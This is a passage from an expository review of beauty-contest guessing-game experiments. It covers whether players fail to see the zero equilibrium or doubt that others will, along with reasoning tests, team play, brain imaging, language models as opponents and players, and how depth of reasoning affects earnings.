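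A low guess is therefore weaker evidence of reasoning in this game than in Nagel's. Someone who chose zero may have worked out the equilibrium, or may have picked the first number that came to mind.

Benhabib and colleagues also tried giving players a better reference point. In one version, each player saw a private number drawn at random from a bell curve centered on zero, and their target was that number plus p times the others' average. If everyone guesses their own private number, the others average about zero, so each player's best guess is their private number. Only 14 to 18 percent of guesses matched it, but guesses varied much less than in the game without private numbers. Students who first played with private numbers also guessed closer to zero when they later played without them, although they had seen no results in between.

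## Do players fail to see the answer, or do they doubt that others will?

Among students, most first guesses above zero come from people who haven't found the answer. In two-player games, where doubts about the other player are irrelevant, about nine in ten students choose a positive number. Doubt matters more for people who have worked out the equilibrium, including many newspaper readers. Players also guess higher or lower depending on what they expect of their opponents, even if they never get as far as zero.

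### One guess, two explanations

Someone who guesses 15 in a game with p = 2/3 may have started from 50, taken three steps of reasoning and been unable to go further. Or they may have worked out that zero is the equilibrium, decided that the others would take only two steps and guess about 22, and taken two thirds of that. Grosskopf and Nagel point out that nobody can tell from the guess alone which kind of player made it.

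A player who doubts the others may think that some of them can't find the equilibrium, or may trust their reasoning but expect them to guess high because they have doubts too. The economist Charles Plott, whom Nagel and colleagues cite, argued more broadly that rational people who expect others to behave irrationally can produce results that look irrational.

The two explanations differ on what would bring guesses down. If doubt is the obstacle, players should choose zero once they are sure their opponents will see the answer, or once the best guess no longer depends on what their opponents do. If players haven't found the answer themselves, reassuring them about the others won't be enough.

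### What newspaper readers wrote

The most direct evidence that players doubt others comes from newspaper readers who explained their guesses. According to Grosskopf and Nagel's summary of the published newspaper study, almost half of these readers identified zero as the equilibrium, and 80 percent of those chose another number because they expected others not to choose zero.

The 1999 working paper gives a lower figure, 58 percent. Nagel and colleagues drew a random sample of 50 comments from *Spektrum* readers who had described the reasoning all the way to the equilibrium. Of these readers, 29 guessed higher than the equilibrium and 21 chose a number from 0 to 1. In both versions, more than half of the people who had found the equilibrium chose to guess above it.

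They didn't move far from zero, though. The 50 readers guessed 6 on average, and 40 of them guessed below 10. The 29 who held back must have averaged about 10, still below the winning number of 14.7. If this sample is typical, readers who see zero but doubt that others will mostly guess well below the popular choices of 22 and 33.

Nagel and colleagues also question whether the 21 readers who chose the equilibrium were more rational than the others, since those readers had little reason to expect nearly everyone else to choose it too. Psychologists call the tendency to assume that others think as we do the false consensus effect.

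One entry came from a mathematics class in Göttingen, whose students had trouble both finding the answer and judging how many others would find it. About half the class first wanted to submit their favorite numbers. One student objected that nothing above 66 2/3 could win, and another suggested multiplying 33 1/3 by 2/3 twice. When the students realized they could keep multiplying forever, many gave up because they thought this could never lead to a solution. The rest concluded that they should send in a very small number, but couldn't agree on how many other readers would conclude the same. One student thought that people who read such a magazine must be quite sophisticated. The class entered 0.0228623, which did not win.

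These comments come from a self-selected group. Everyone had chosen to enter the contests, and in *Expansión* and *Spektrum* they also chose whether to explain their guesses. Someone who found the solution has more reason to write about it than someone who guessed a birthday. The share of readers who identified zero is therefore probably too high an estimate for all entrants, and much too high for students with five minutes to think. Some of the reasons may also be justifications that readers came up with after choosing a number.

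### Games in which doubt is irrelevant

In a two-player game, a guess of zero never loses. If players in larger groups guessed high only because they doubted that others would see the answer, nearly everyone would choose zero when playing in a pair.

Only 13 of the 132 students in Barcelona who started with the two-player game chose zero in the first round, and 28 guessed above 50. About 90 percent chose a dominated number, which Grosskopf and Nagel think may be the highest share observed in an experimental game. In Nagel's larger groups with p below 1, about 10 percent or fewer chose numbers above the highest possible target.

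*The two-person beauty contest* (Grosskopf and Nagel, 2008) reports that economic researchers at conferences also chose numbers significantly above zero when they first played the game. They knew what a dominant choice was and could presumably have found one if they had looked.

A later experiment gave almost the same result for students. Barak and Costa-Gomes, in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play two-player games with p = 1/2 and p = 2/3, mixed in with larger games, and showed them no results between games. Six students chose zero in both two-player games. Ten chose it in only one, and just one of those ten did so in the earlier game. So 7 of the 72 chose zero the first time, or 9.7 percent, compared with 9.8 percent in Barcelona. Fifteen chose it the second time, which suggests that some students needed only another chance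 to think.

However, a player who guesses above zero in a pair may still know the equilibrium. They might see that the reasoning leads to zero, expect their partner to say 50, and choose 25, which hits the target exactly. This player doubts their partner and has failed to notice that the doubts don't matter. The two-player results show that most people miss the dominant choice, but not necessarily that they couldn't follow the argument for zero in a larger group.

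### Moving between pairs and larger groups

A player who understands both games but doubts that others do should choose zero with one partner and a positive number in a large group. Grosskopf and Nagel looked for this pattern by having the same students play both games.

When students who saw full results moved from ten rounds in pairs to a group of 16 or 18, their guesses rose significantly, and 8 of the 34 went from zero to a positive number. That rise alone would fit the idea that players see the answer but doubt that others will. But guesses also rose among another 36 students, who moved from the group to pairs. If they had understood the two-player game, they would have gone straight to zero.

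Grosskopf and Nagel therefore attribute much of the rise to a restart effect, in which players guess higher whenever a new game begins. In the reverse order, 6 of the 36 students switched from a positive number to zero when they moved to pairs. Counting the eight who switched the other way, 14 of the 70 students changed their guess as a rational player who doubts others would.

Even that number may be too high. Some of the eight could have reached zero in pairs by copying their partner and then guessed higher because the game was new. Some of the six had just seen guesses fall for four rounds and may have reached zero by following the trend.

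### Did players misunderstand the rules?

A third possibility is that many people who choose a positive number in a pair are trying to solve a different game from the one the experimenter has in mind. Chou, McConnell and colleagues (2008), in *The control of game form recognition in experiments*, argue that players often don't grasp the "game form", or how the possible choices lead to outcomes and payments. Rosemarie Nagel, who had helped to produce the original finding, co-wrote the paper.

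Chou and colleagues presented the two-player game in several ways. Some people did not recognize its structure when the description was abstract, but people chose the dominant option when the researchers recast it as a simple equivalent game in a familiar setting. The researchers conclude that people can choose strategically, and that an experimenter whose players misread the game is not really testing game theory.

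This is a good reason not to treat every guess of 60 as a failure of strategic reasoning. But a simpler version of the game may also leave players less to work out. If the instructions said that the lower number wins, almost anyone could see that zero was best. In the usual version, players have to work this out themselves, and those who don't may still have understood every sentence in the instructions.

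Barak and Costa-Gomes's experiment provides a partial check. Before playing, students had three attempts to identify the winner from three given guesses. That was a weak test, because a student picking at random each time would pass about 70 percent of the time. But near the end of the experiment, the students played against opponents whose numbers appeared on the screen, and they could use a calculator. With two such opponents, 69 of the 72 students chose a winning number, and with eight, 59 did.

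Most of these students therefore understood how the winner was determined, at least by the end. Yet 56 of the 72 had not chosen zero in either two-player game. Misreading the rules may explain some of those choices, but most of these students seem to have understood the rules without seeing what followed from them.

### Changing the opponents

Researchers can also keep the game the same and change whom people play against. *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels* (Agranov, Potamites and colleagues, 2012) did this with 329 undergraduates in New York and Vancouver. Each student was in a group of eight with p = 2/3 and could win $10.

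One group of students played against each other. A second group played against guesses made earlier by seven economics graduate students, and was told that these opponents had training in such games. A third group played against seven computers that the students knew picked numbers at random from 0 to 100.

| Opponents | Students | Average guess | Median guess | 30–37 | 20–25 | 13–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
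| Other undergraduates | 91 | 35.1 | 33 | 25% | 18% | 8% |
| Graduate students | 99 | 28.6 | 27 | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Random computers | 85 | 34.3 | 33 | 49% | not reported | not reported |

Undergraduates guessed lower against the graduate students. Ten percent chose a number below 1, which nobody did against other undergraduates. Some people who can reason their way to zero, or close to it, evidently choose such a number only when they expect their opponents to do the same.

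Playing against computers that guess at random is a cleaner test of ability, because players don't have to wonder how their opponents reason. Even a player who could take ten steps should take only one. The guess that hits the expected target is 31.8, or 33.3 for a player who ignores their own effect on the average. Just under half the students guessed between 30 and 37, and Agranov and colleagues conclude that the other 51 percent were unable to give a best reply.

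That conclusion is too harsh on students who guessed just outside the interval. With seven random opponents, the target is typically about 6 points above or below its average, so a guess of 28 or 29 would win nearly as often as 32. Still, the interval is eight numbers wide, and a student who did the simplest calculation would have guessed a number inside it.

The researchers also describe an auction experiment by Ivanov and coauthors that removes doubt about opponents in another way, by having people bid against their own earlier choices. About 40 percent of the participants bid too much, and about 80 percent of these did not make the best reply to their own earlier bids. Uncertainty about how opponents think can hardly explain this failure.

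### The same student against different opponents

Comparing separate groups of students can't show whether any one person would change their guess, so Agranov and colleagues asked each of the 54 students in Vancouver for eight guesses at once. The first guess was for a game against seven computers that guessed at random, and each later guess was for a game with one more computer replaced by a graduate student. The students saw no results between guesses.

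Most of the 54 players fell into two groups. Twenty-three lowered their guess at least once as the number of graduate students increased, and never raised it. Another 24 raised and lowered their guesses with no consistent pattern. Five gave the same number throughout, and the remaining two guessed higher against stronger opponents.

| Graduate students among the seven opponents | Average guess of the 23 who went down | Average guess of the 24 who were erratic |
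|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.3 | 46.4 |
| 2 | 29.1 | 42.6 |
| 5 | 21.7 | 46.8 |
| 7 | 16.2 | 45.4 |

The 23 students responded sensibly to their opponents. Against random computers, 19 of them guessed between 31 and 34. Against seven graduate students, they guessed 16.2 on average. That is two thirds of 24.3, so they seem to have expected the graduate students to guess about 24. The paper also gives 14.8 for this expectation, but that doesn't fit the guesses.

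The answer sheet listed the eight groups in order, which may have led students to think their answers should also follow an order. Agranov and colleagues reply that nearly half the students ignored any such hint. This doesn't rule out an effect on the other half, but a hint about order can't explain why so many of them began within two points of the right answer against the computers.

The erratic students are harder to interpret. Their guesses averaged close to 50 whoever they were playing, and typically jumped by 10 or more from one line to the next. If they had understood the game but doubted that other people would, they should at least have responded well when playing against seven computers, but as a group they did not.

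### What a moving guess reveals

When the same person guesses 33 against computers and 16 against graduate students, the 33 can't have been the limit of their reasoning. This undermines any classification that assumes that anyone who guesses near 33 can take only one step.

*Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2014) presents a theory that separates the two influences. Players act as if they weigh the effort of thinking further against what they could gain from it. The effort depends on their skill at this kind of reasoning, and the gain depends on the payoffs. Together these determine how far a player understands the game. The player's choice also depends on how far they think the opponent has reasoned.

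In the beauty contest, a simple version of this idea is

steps used = the smaller of (own depth) and (opponents' expected depth + 1).

A player who can reason at most four steps will take two steps and guess 22.2 if they expect the others to take one. If they learn that the others are experts who will take three, they take four and guess 9.9. Against even better opponents, they still guess 9.9. A player who can reason at most two steps guesses 22.2 in all three cases.

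So when a player guesses lower against stronger opponents, we can tell that they were able to reason further than their earlier guess showed, but not how much further. If their guess stays the same, they may have reached their limit, or they may not believe that the new opponents are any better.

Even when a player's guess falls, the player may have taken fewer steps of reasoning than the guess implies. An undergraduate might vaguely expect economics graduate students to guess about 24, then multiply by 2/3 to get 16. That takes one calculation, but it looks like almost three steps from 50. Agranov and colleagues make a similar point about their own model, in which students need only give one best reply once they have a belief about what the graduate students will choose.

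On Alaoui and Penta's account, some of the Barcelona students may have been able to find the dominant choice but stopped thinking before they got there, because the small prize didn't seem worth the effort. Their failure would then depend on the stakes as well as on their ability.

### Opponents who never make a mistake

Playing against computers that guess at random tests only whether a player can take one step of reasoning. To find out how many steps people can take when they have no reason to doubt the other players, an experimenter needs perfectly rational opponents and a problem that requires more than one step.

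Bayer and Renou, in *Measuring the Depth of Iteration in Humans*, used a logic puzzle about hats. One person and three computers each wear a red or white hat. They can see the other hats but not their own, and they all know that at least one is red. In each round, everyone states whether they can work out the color of their own hat.

A player who sees no red hats knows at once that their own is red. Someone who sees one red hat has to wait a round. If the player wearing that hat can't tell its color, they must see another red hat, which can only be the waiting player's own. Each additional red hat a player sees requires another step.

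Normally the person also has to trust the others, because an answer of "I can't know" is informative only if it is correct. Bayer and Renou told the 94 participants that the computers always gave the logically correct answer. Each participant attempted seven puzzles that took one to four steps, without learning whether their answers were right, and lost 2.50 Australian dollars for every mistake.

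On average, the participants managed between two and three steps of reasoning. In earlier experiments with human opponents, correct play had dropped sharply between one and two steps, which suggests that doubt about others had made people look less capable than they were. But even without that doubt, most people managed only a few steps, and their remaining mistakes must have come from their own reasoning.

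The puzzle differs enough from the beauty contest that the number of steps may not carry over. It also has a definite end, while the reasoning in a beauty contest approaches zero without reaching it. Many of the students in Göttingen gave up when they came to this endless series of steps.

### Playing against language models

Barak and Costa-Gomes used language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, as another kind of opponent. Their 72 students first played three-person games against other students. Later they played a game with p = 2/3 and a £3 prize against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. The instructions named ChatGPT and Claude but not the versions.

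| | Against two students | Against two language models |
|---|---|---|
| Average guess | 29 | 23 |
| Students who chose zero | 3 (4.2%) | 11 (15.3%) |

Half the students guessed lower against the models, by 18.2 on average. Just over a third guessed higher, by 7.3 on average, and the rest didn't change their number. Much of the difference between the averages came from the extra zeros.

Of the 11 students who chose zero against the models, six said that the models could work out that zero was the answer or would know it from similar problems. These six had evidently found the equilibrium themselves and trusted the models to find it too, as the doubt explanation predicts. Four others expected the models to cooperate by choosing zero so that everyone could share the prize. This reason is odd, because the three players would share the prize equally if they all chose the same number, whatever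 it was, and sharing gives the group no more money than a single winner would get.

Both models in fact chose 50. The students who guessed zero still won, because the target was 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. Any guess below 50 would have won. Both models are long out of date, and students might expect newer ones to play differently, but the experiment depends on what the students believed, not on how well the models played.

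The order of the tasks is a more serious problem. Everyone played against people first, and Weber's experiment showed that guesses can fall when people just get more chances to think. In one of the four sessions, the three-person game with p = 2/3 was the first game the students played. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left out that session, the difference between the averages shrank from 6 to 4.1 and was no longer statistically significant. The share of zeros still rose from 5.6 to 16.7 percent, but with only 54 students this could be chance (p-value 0.066). The written reasons are therefore better evidence than the fall in the average that players doubt others will see the answer.

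### How much does each explanation account for?

Barak and Costa-Gomes had the same 72 students play in pairs and in groups of three, so their data give a rough estimate of how many saw the answer but doubted that others would. Sixteen students chose zero in at least one two-player game, but only three chose it against two other students with p = 2/3. At least 13 students, or 18 percent, could therefore find zero when it was safe but chose a higher number when it was risky. This is close to the 20 percent in Barcelona whose switches between games fitted the doubt explanation.

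Both figures are high estimates of the role of doubt. A student who notices that the lower of two numbers always wins has not necessarily followed the longer argument for zero in a larger group. And 78 percent of Barak and Costa-Gomes's students never chose zero in a pair; few of them can have known the answer and held back. So among students, doubt alone probably explains at most about a fifth of the positive first guesses. Most of the rest came from players who hadn't found the answer, whether because they couldn't see it, misread the game or stopped thinking early.

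In Vancouver, 43 percent of the students lowered their guesses against stronger opponents, about twice the share who seem able to find zero. Many players who never consider the equilibrium still form an expectation about the others and base their guesses on it. Their limited reasoning keeps them from reaching zero, and their expectations help determine whether they guess 33 or 16.

The proportions are different among people who have worked out the equilibrium. In the *Spektrum* sample, more than half of those who wrote down the equilibrium still guessed a higher number, and the natural explanation is that they doubted others would choose it. But they guessed about 10, so readers like them can't account for the large peaks at 33 and 22. Those peaks probably consist mostly of people who stopped reasoning much earlier.

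## Does it matter who is playing?

Who is playing has more effect on how fast guesses fall than on where they start. In an experiment with 780 students, those who did well on a reasoning test started with guesses as high as those who did badly, but moved closer to zero in later rounds. Teams that agree on a single number also learn faster than individuals. In repeated games, players who reason a little further than their opponents earn more, but the player who reasons furthest often loses.

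### Reasoning tests and guesses

In *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, Gill and Prowse (2016) gave students at the University of Arizona a 60-question Raven test, in which people choose the piece that completes a visual pattern. They split the students in each session into a high-scoring half and a low-scoring half, and put them in groups of three. Some groups had only high scorers, some had only low scorers, and the rest had both. Everyone knew whether they and their opponents were high or low scorers.

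Each group played ten rounds with p = 0.7 and saw all three guesses after every round. The winner of each round got $6. Players had to choose whole numbers, but with three players and this multiplier, zero is still the only equilibrium.

In the first round, high scorers guessed 42.9 on average and low scorers 43.6. With this many students, the experiment would probably have detected a difference of 4 points. By the tenth round, groups of high scorers averaged 4.3 and groups of low scorers 8.2. The next table shows how often groups were at or near the equilibrium in the last two rounds.

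| Group | All three chose 0 | Average of 1 or less | Average of 2 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers only | 29% | 45% | 54% |
| Mixed | 15% | 28% | 37% |
| Low scorers only | 13% | 25% | 31% |

Mixed groups did little better than groups of low scorers. A group is in equilibrium only when all three members choose zero, so one player who keeps guessing higher can keep the group out of equilibrium. Even in groups of high scorers, at least one member guessed above zero most of the time.

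Gill and Prowse cite two experiments in which people played only once and those with higher test scores did guess lower. Burnham and coauthors had 656 people compete for one prize and tested them on analogies, number series and logical series. Brañas-Garza and coauthors used groups of 24 and two other tests. Raven scores made no difference to the guesses, as in Gill and Prowse's first round, but people with higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test guessed lower. That test has three questions, each with a tempting wrong answer.

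The evidence is mixed on whether a good first guess depends less on spotting patterns than on distrusting the first number that comes to mind. In Agranov and colleagues' work on thinking time, people who were good at updating probabilities lowered their guesses more as they thought, but scores on the reflection test made no difference.

### How high scorers learned

Gill and Prowse compared how the students learned by fitting a level-k model, in which a player's level is the number of steps they take from the last average. The table shows the average level they estimated.

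| | Against their own kind | In mixed groups |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers | 1.97 | 1.76 |
| Low scorers | 1.63 | 1.52 |

High scorers reasoned significantly further, in the statistical sense, when both opponents were also high scorers. Low scorers showed no significant response to their opponents. The students in Vancouver were split in a similar way. But the high scorers' response was small. If the last average was 20, moving from level 1.76 to 1.97 lowers a guess from 10.7 to 9.9.

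Among players in the top half of test scores, a score one standard deviation higher went with an average guess 4.0 lower over the ten rounds. In the bottom half, the difference was 0.6 and could easily be chance.

Personality also mattered. Gill and Prowse gave questionnaires to 270 of the students, all of whom played in groups made up entirely of high scorers or entirely of low scorers, and condensed the answers into three factors. One factor reflected agreeableness and emotional stability. Students who were one standard deviation higher on it guessed 1.2 lower on average and earned 13 cents more a round. Students whose test scores were one standard deviation higher guessed 2.2 lower and earned 11 cents more. The other two factors, which mainly captured traits such as conscientiousness and openness, had no significant effect.

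Gill and Prowse point to psychological research linking agreeableness to a better understanding of other people's thoughts. This is a plausible reason for agreeable people to do well in a game about predicting others. But the factor combines agreeableness with emotional stability, so we can't tell from the result which trait helped.

### Teams that submit one number

Companies and central banks often make decisions in committees, so Kocher and Sutter (2005), in *The Decision Maker Matters*, compared individuals with small teams whose members had to agree on one guess. The teams learned faster than the individuals, but they were not smarter decision makers as such. Teams earned significantly more when they competed against individuals.

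Teams' lack of an initial advantage is a little surprising, because good arguments tend to spread within a team, so it should reason about as well as its best member. In experiments where partners send each other written suggestions, more sophisticated arguments change the minds of less sophisticated players more than the reverse.

But a good argument can spread only if somebody on the team thinks of it. Before the first round, many teams may have no one who reasons beyond the usual one or two steps. Once the results appear, a team needs only one member to notice that the average keeps falling and tell the others.

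On this account, bigger teams should learn faster, at least up to a point. If one person in five notices the pattern, a pair will include at least one such person 36 percent of the time, and a team of four 59 percent. Sutter's *Are four heads better than two?* (2004) examines team size.

Discussion may also prevent some of the sudden guesses of 100 that disrupt learning, because a frustrated team member has to persuade the others first.

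In *Individual or team decision-making*, Kocher, Strauß and Sutter (2006) let people choose whether to play alone or in a team. About 60 percent chose a team, and teams won significantly more often than individuals. This is weaker evidence that teamwork itself helps, since people who choose a team may differ in other ways from people who prefer to play alone.

### What brain scans add

In a 2009 experiment described in *The neural basis of bounded rational behavior*, Coricelli and Nagel scanned people's brains during the game. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. In some trials, a person played against nine other people. In others, a computer picked the other nine numbers at random, and the player knew this. The multiplier varied, and the prize was always 10 euros.

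Of the 20 people scanned, seven guessed near 50 × p against the computer but reasoned at least two steps against people. Ten guessed near 50 × p against both, and three guessed more or less at random.

Coricelli and Nagel then compared brain activity in the two kinds of trial. Playing against people produced more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the middle of the forehead that many studies link to thinking about other people's thoughts. This activity was stronger in the seven who reasoned further. In the ten who stayed at one step, the extra activity was mainly in the nearby anterior cingulate cortex, which researchers often associate with thinking about oneself.

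The mental arithmetic could have caused some of this difference, because a second step means another multiplication. Coricelli and Nagel checked this by having the players multiply a number by the multiplier once or twice outside the game. This activated areas of the parietal cortex, further back in the brain, but not the medial prefrontal cortex. The extra activity therefore doesn't seem to come from calculation alone.

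They also measured strategic IQ, their term for how close a player's guesses came to the target over all the trials. Players with more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex scored higher, while accuracy in the arithmetic task was unrelated to the score. This evidence is not entirely separate, because guesses based on two steps of reasoning are often near the target, so players who reason further will tend to have a higher strategic IQ by definition.

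Twenty people is a small sample for comparing individuals. If a study of this size finds a correlation of 0.5, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The scans also can't show whether people reason further because this region is more active, or whether it is more active because they have decided to think harder about their opponents.

Other studies don't point to a single brain region for depth of reasoning either. *Neural Mechanisms of Belief Inference during Cooperative Games* used a stag hunt, in which players gain most by cooperating but risk being let down. Medial prefrontal activity tracked a player's uncertainty about the other's strategy, while depth of reasoning correlated with activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, further to the side. Coricelli and Nagel also found more dorsolateral activity in players who reasoned further, so the two studies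 partly agree.

### Language models as players

Language models can guess very differently from people in this game. Huang and colleagues compared the first guesses of 20 models with human records for p = 2/3, using the average distance that guesses would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The distance was 35.5 for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra, 19.1 for Claude Opus 5, 18.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15.3 for Llama 3.3. The closest match, at 10.2, was a version of Socrates, a model trained on social science data. When the models saw results from earlier rounds, the distance for GPT-5.4 fell to 9.4, though some of this would happen anyway because people's guesses also get smaller. The version of Socrates that guessed most like people won only 2 percent of its games against recorded human guesses, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did best with 17 percent. The paper doesn't give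 the group sizes, so these rates are hard to judge; 17 percent would be poor in groups of three but excellent in groups of 20. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5 and found that changing the models' settings could partly reproduce the spread of human guesses, but not the mixture of reasoning behind it. It also cites a 2025 comparison in which leading models guessed around 18 and people around 37.

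### Does reasoning further earn more?

Working out the equilibrium is of little use to a player who overestimates how far the others have reasoned. Suppose ten people play with p = 2/3 and their guesses average 36. The target is 24, so a player who guessed 22 misses by 2. A player who reasoned all the way to the equilibrium and guessed zero misses by 24, and would lose even to someone who guessed 45 and missed by 21.

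When the game is repeated, players who reason further than their opponents often earn more. In Gill and Prowse's mixed groups, high scorers won $3.56 more than low scorers over the ten rounds, while the average player won $20. The difference was only 11 cents in the first round, which could have been due to chance, but it reached 79 cents in the last.

In the mixed groups, high scorers' average guess was only 0.4 below that of low scorers, which is not a significant difference, so they didn't earn this money by guessing lower overall. Players with the same average guess can still get very different results. If the targets in two rounds are 20 and 10, a player who guesses 20 and then 10 hits both, while a player who guesses 15 twice misses by 5 each time.

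Gill and Prowse think high scorers pulled ahead because more of them kept learning. They estimate that 60 percent of high scorers in mixed groups moved up a level during the game, compared with 28 percent of low scorers. When low scorers played among themselves, 66 percent moved up, so they were evidently capable of it. Gill and Prowse suggest that losing to stronger opponents may have discouraged low scorers in mixed groups.

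They also used their model to simulate what a player would earn by always taking the same number of steps from the last average, against opponents who behaved like the students. The table shows total earnings in dollars over rounds 2 to 10.

| Steps | Group of high scorers | Group of low scorers | High scorer in a mixed group | Low scorer in a mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.83 | 8.41 | 8.69 | 8.25 |
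| 1 | 14.00 | 15.22 | 14.75 | 14.22 |
| 2 | 19.14 | 21.03 | 21.22 | 20.70 |
| 3 | 21.96 | 23.53 | 24.27 | 23.85 |
| 4 | 22.59 | 23.18 | 23.42 | 24.03 |

A player who takes three steps earns $8 to $10 more than one who takes a single step. A fourth step makes little difference, and it lowers earnings in two of the four cases. The students took fewer than two steps on average, so most could have won more by guessing lower.

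The best number of steps depends on the game. In Stahl's simulations of Nagel's larger classrooms, players who started with three steps won fewer prizes than those who started with two. One reason may be that a player who overshoots the target can still be the closest to it when there are only two opponents. Suppose p = 0.7 and the last average was 20, so one step gives 14, two give 9.8 and four give 4.8. In a group of three with one player at each number, the player at 4.8 wins. If eight people guess 14, eight guess 9.8 and one guesses 4.8, the players at 9.8 win.

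A player gains from reasoning further only if the opponents don't do the same, because the prize is fixed. Groups of high scorers reached the equilibrium more than twice as often as groups of low scorers, but the average player in both kinds of group earned $2 a round.
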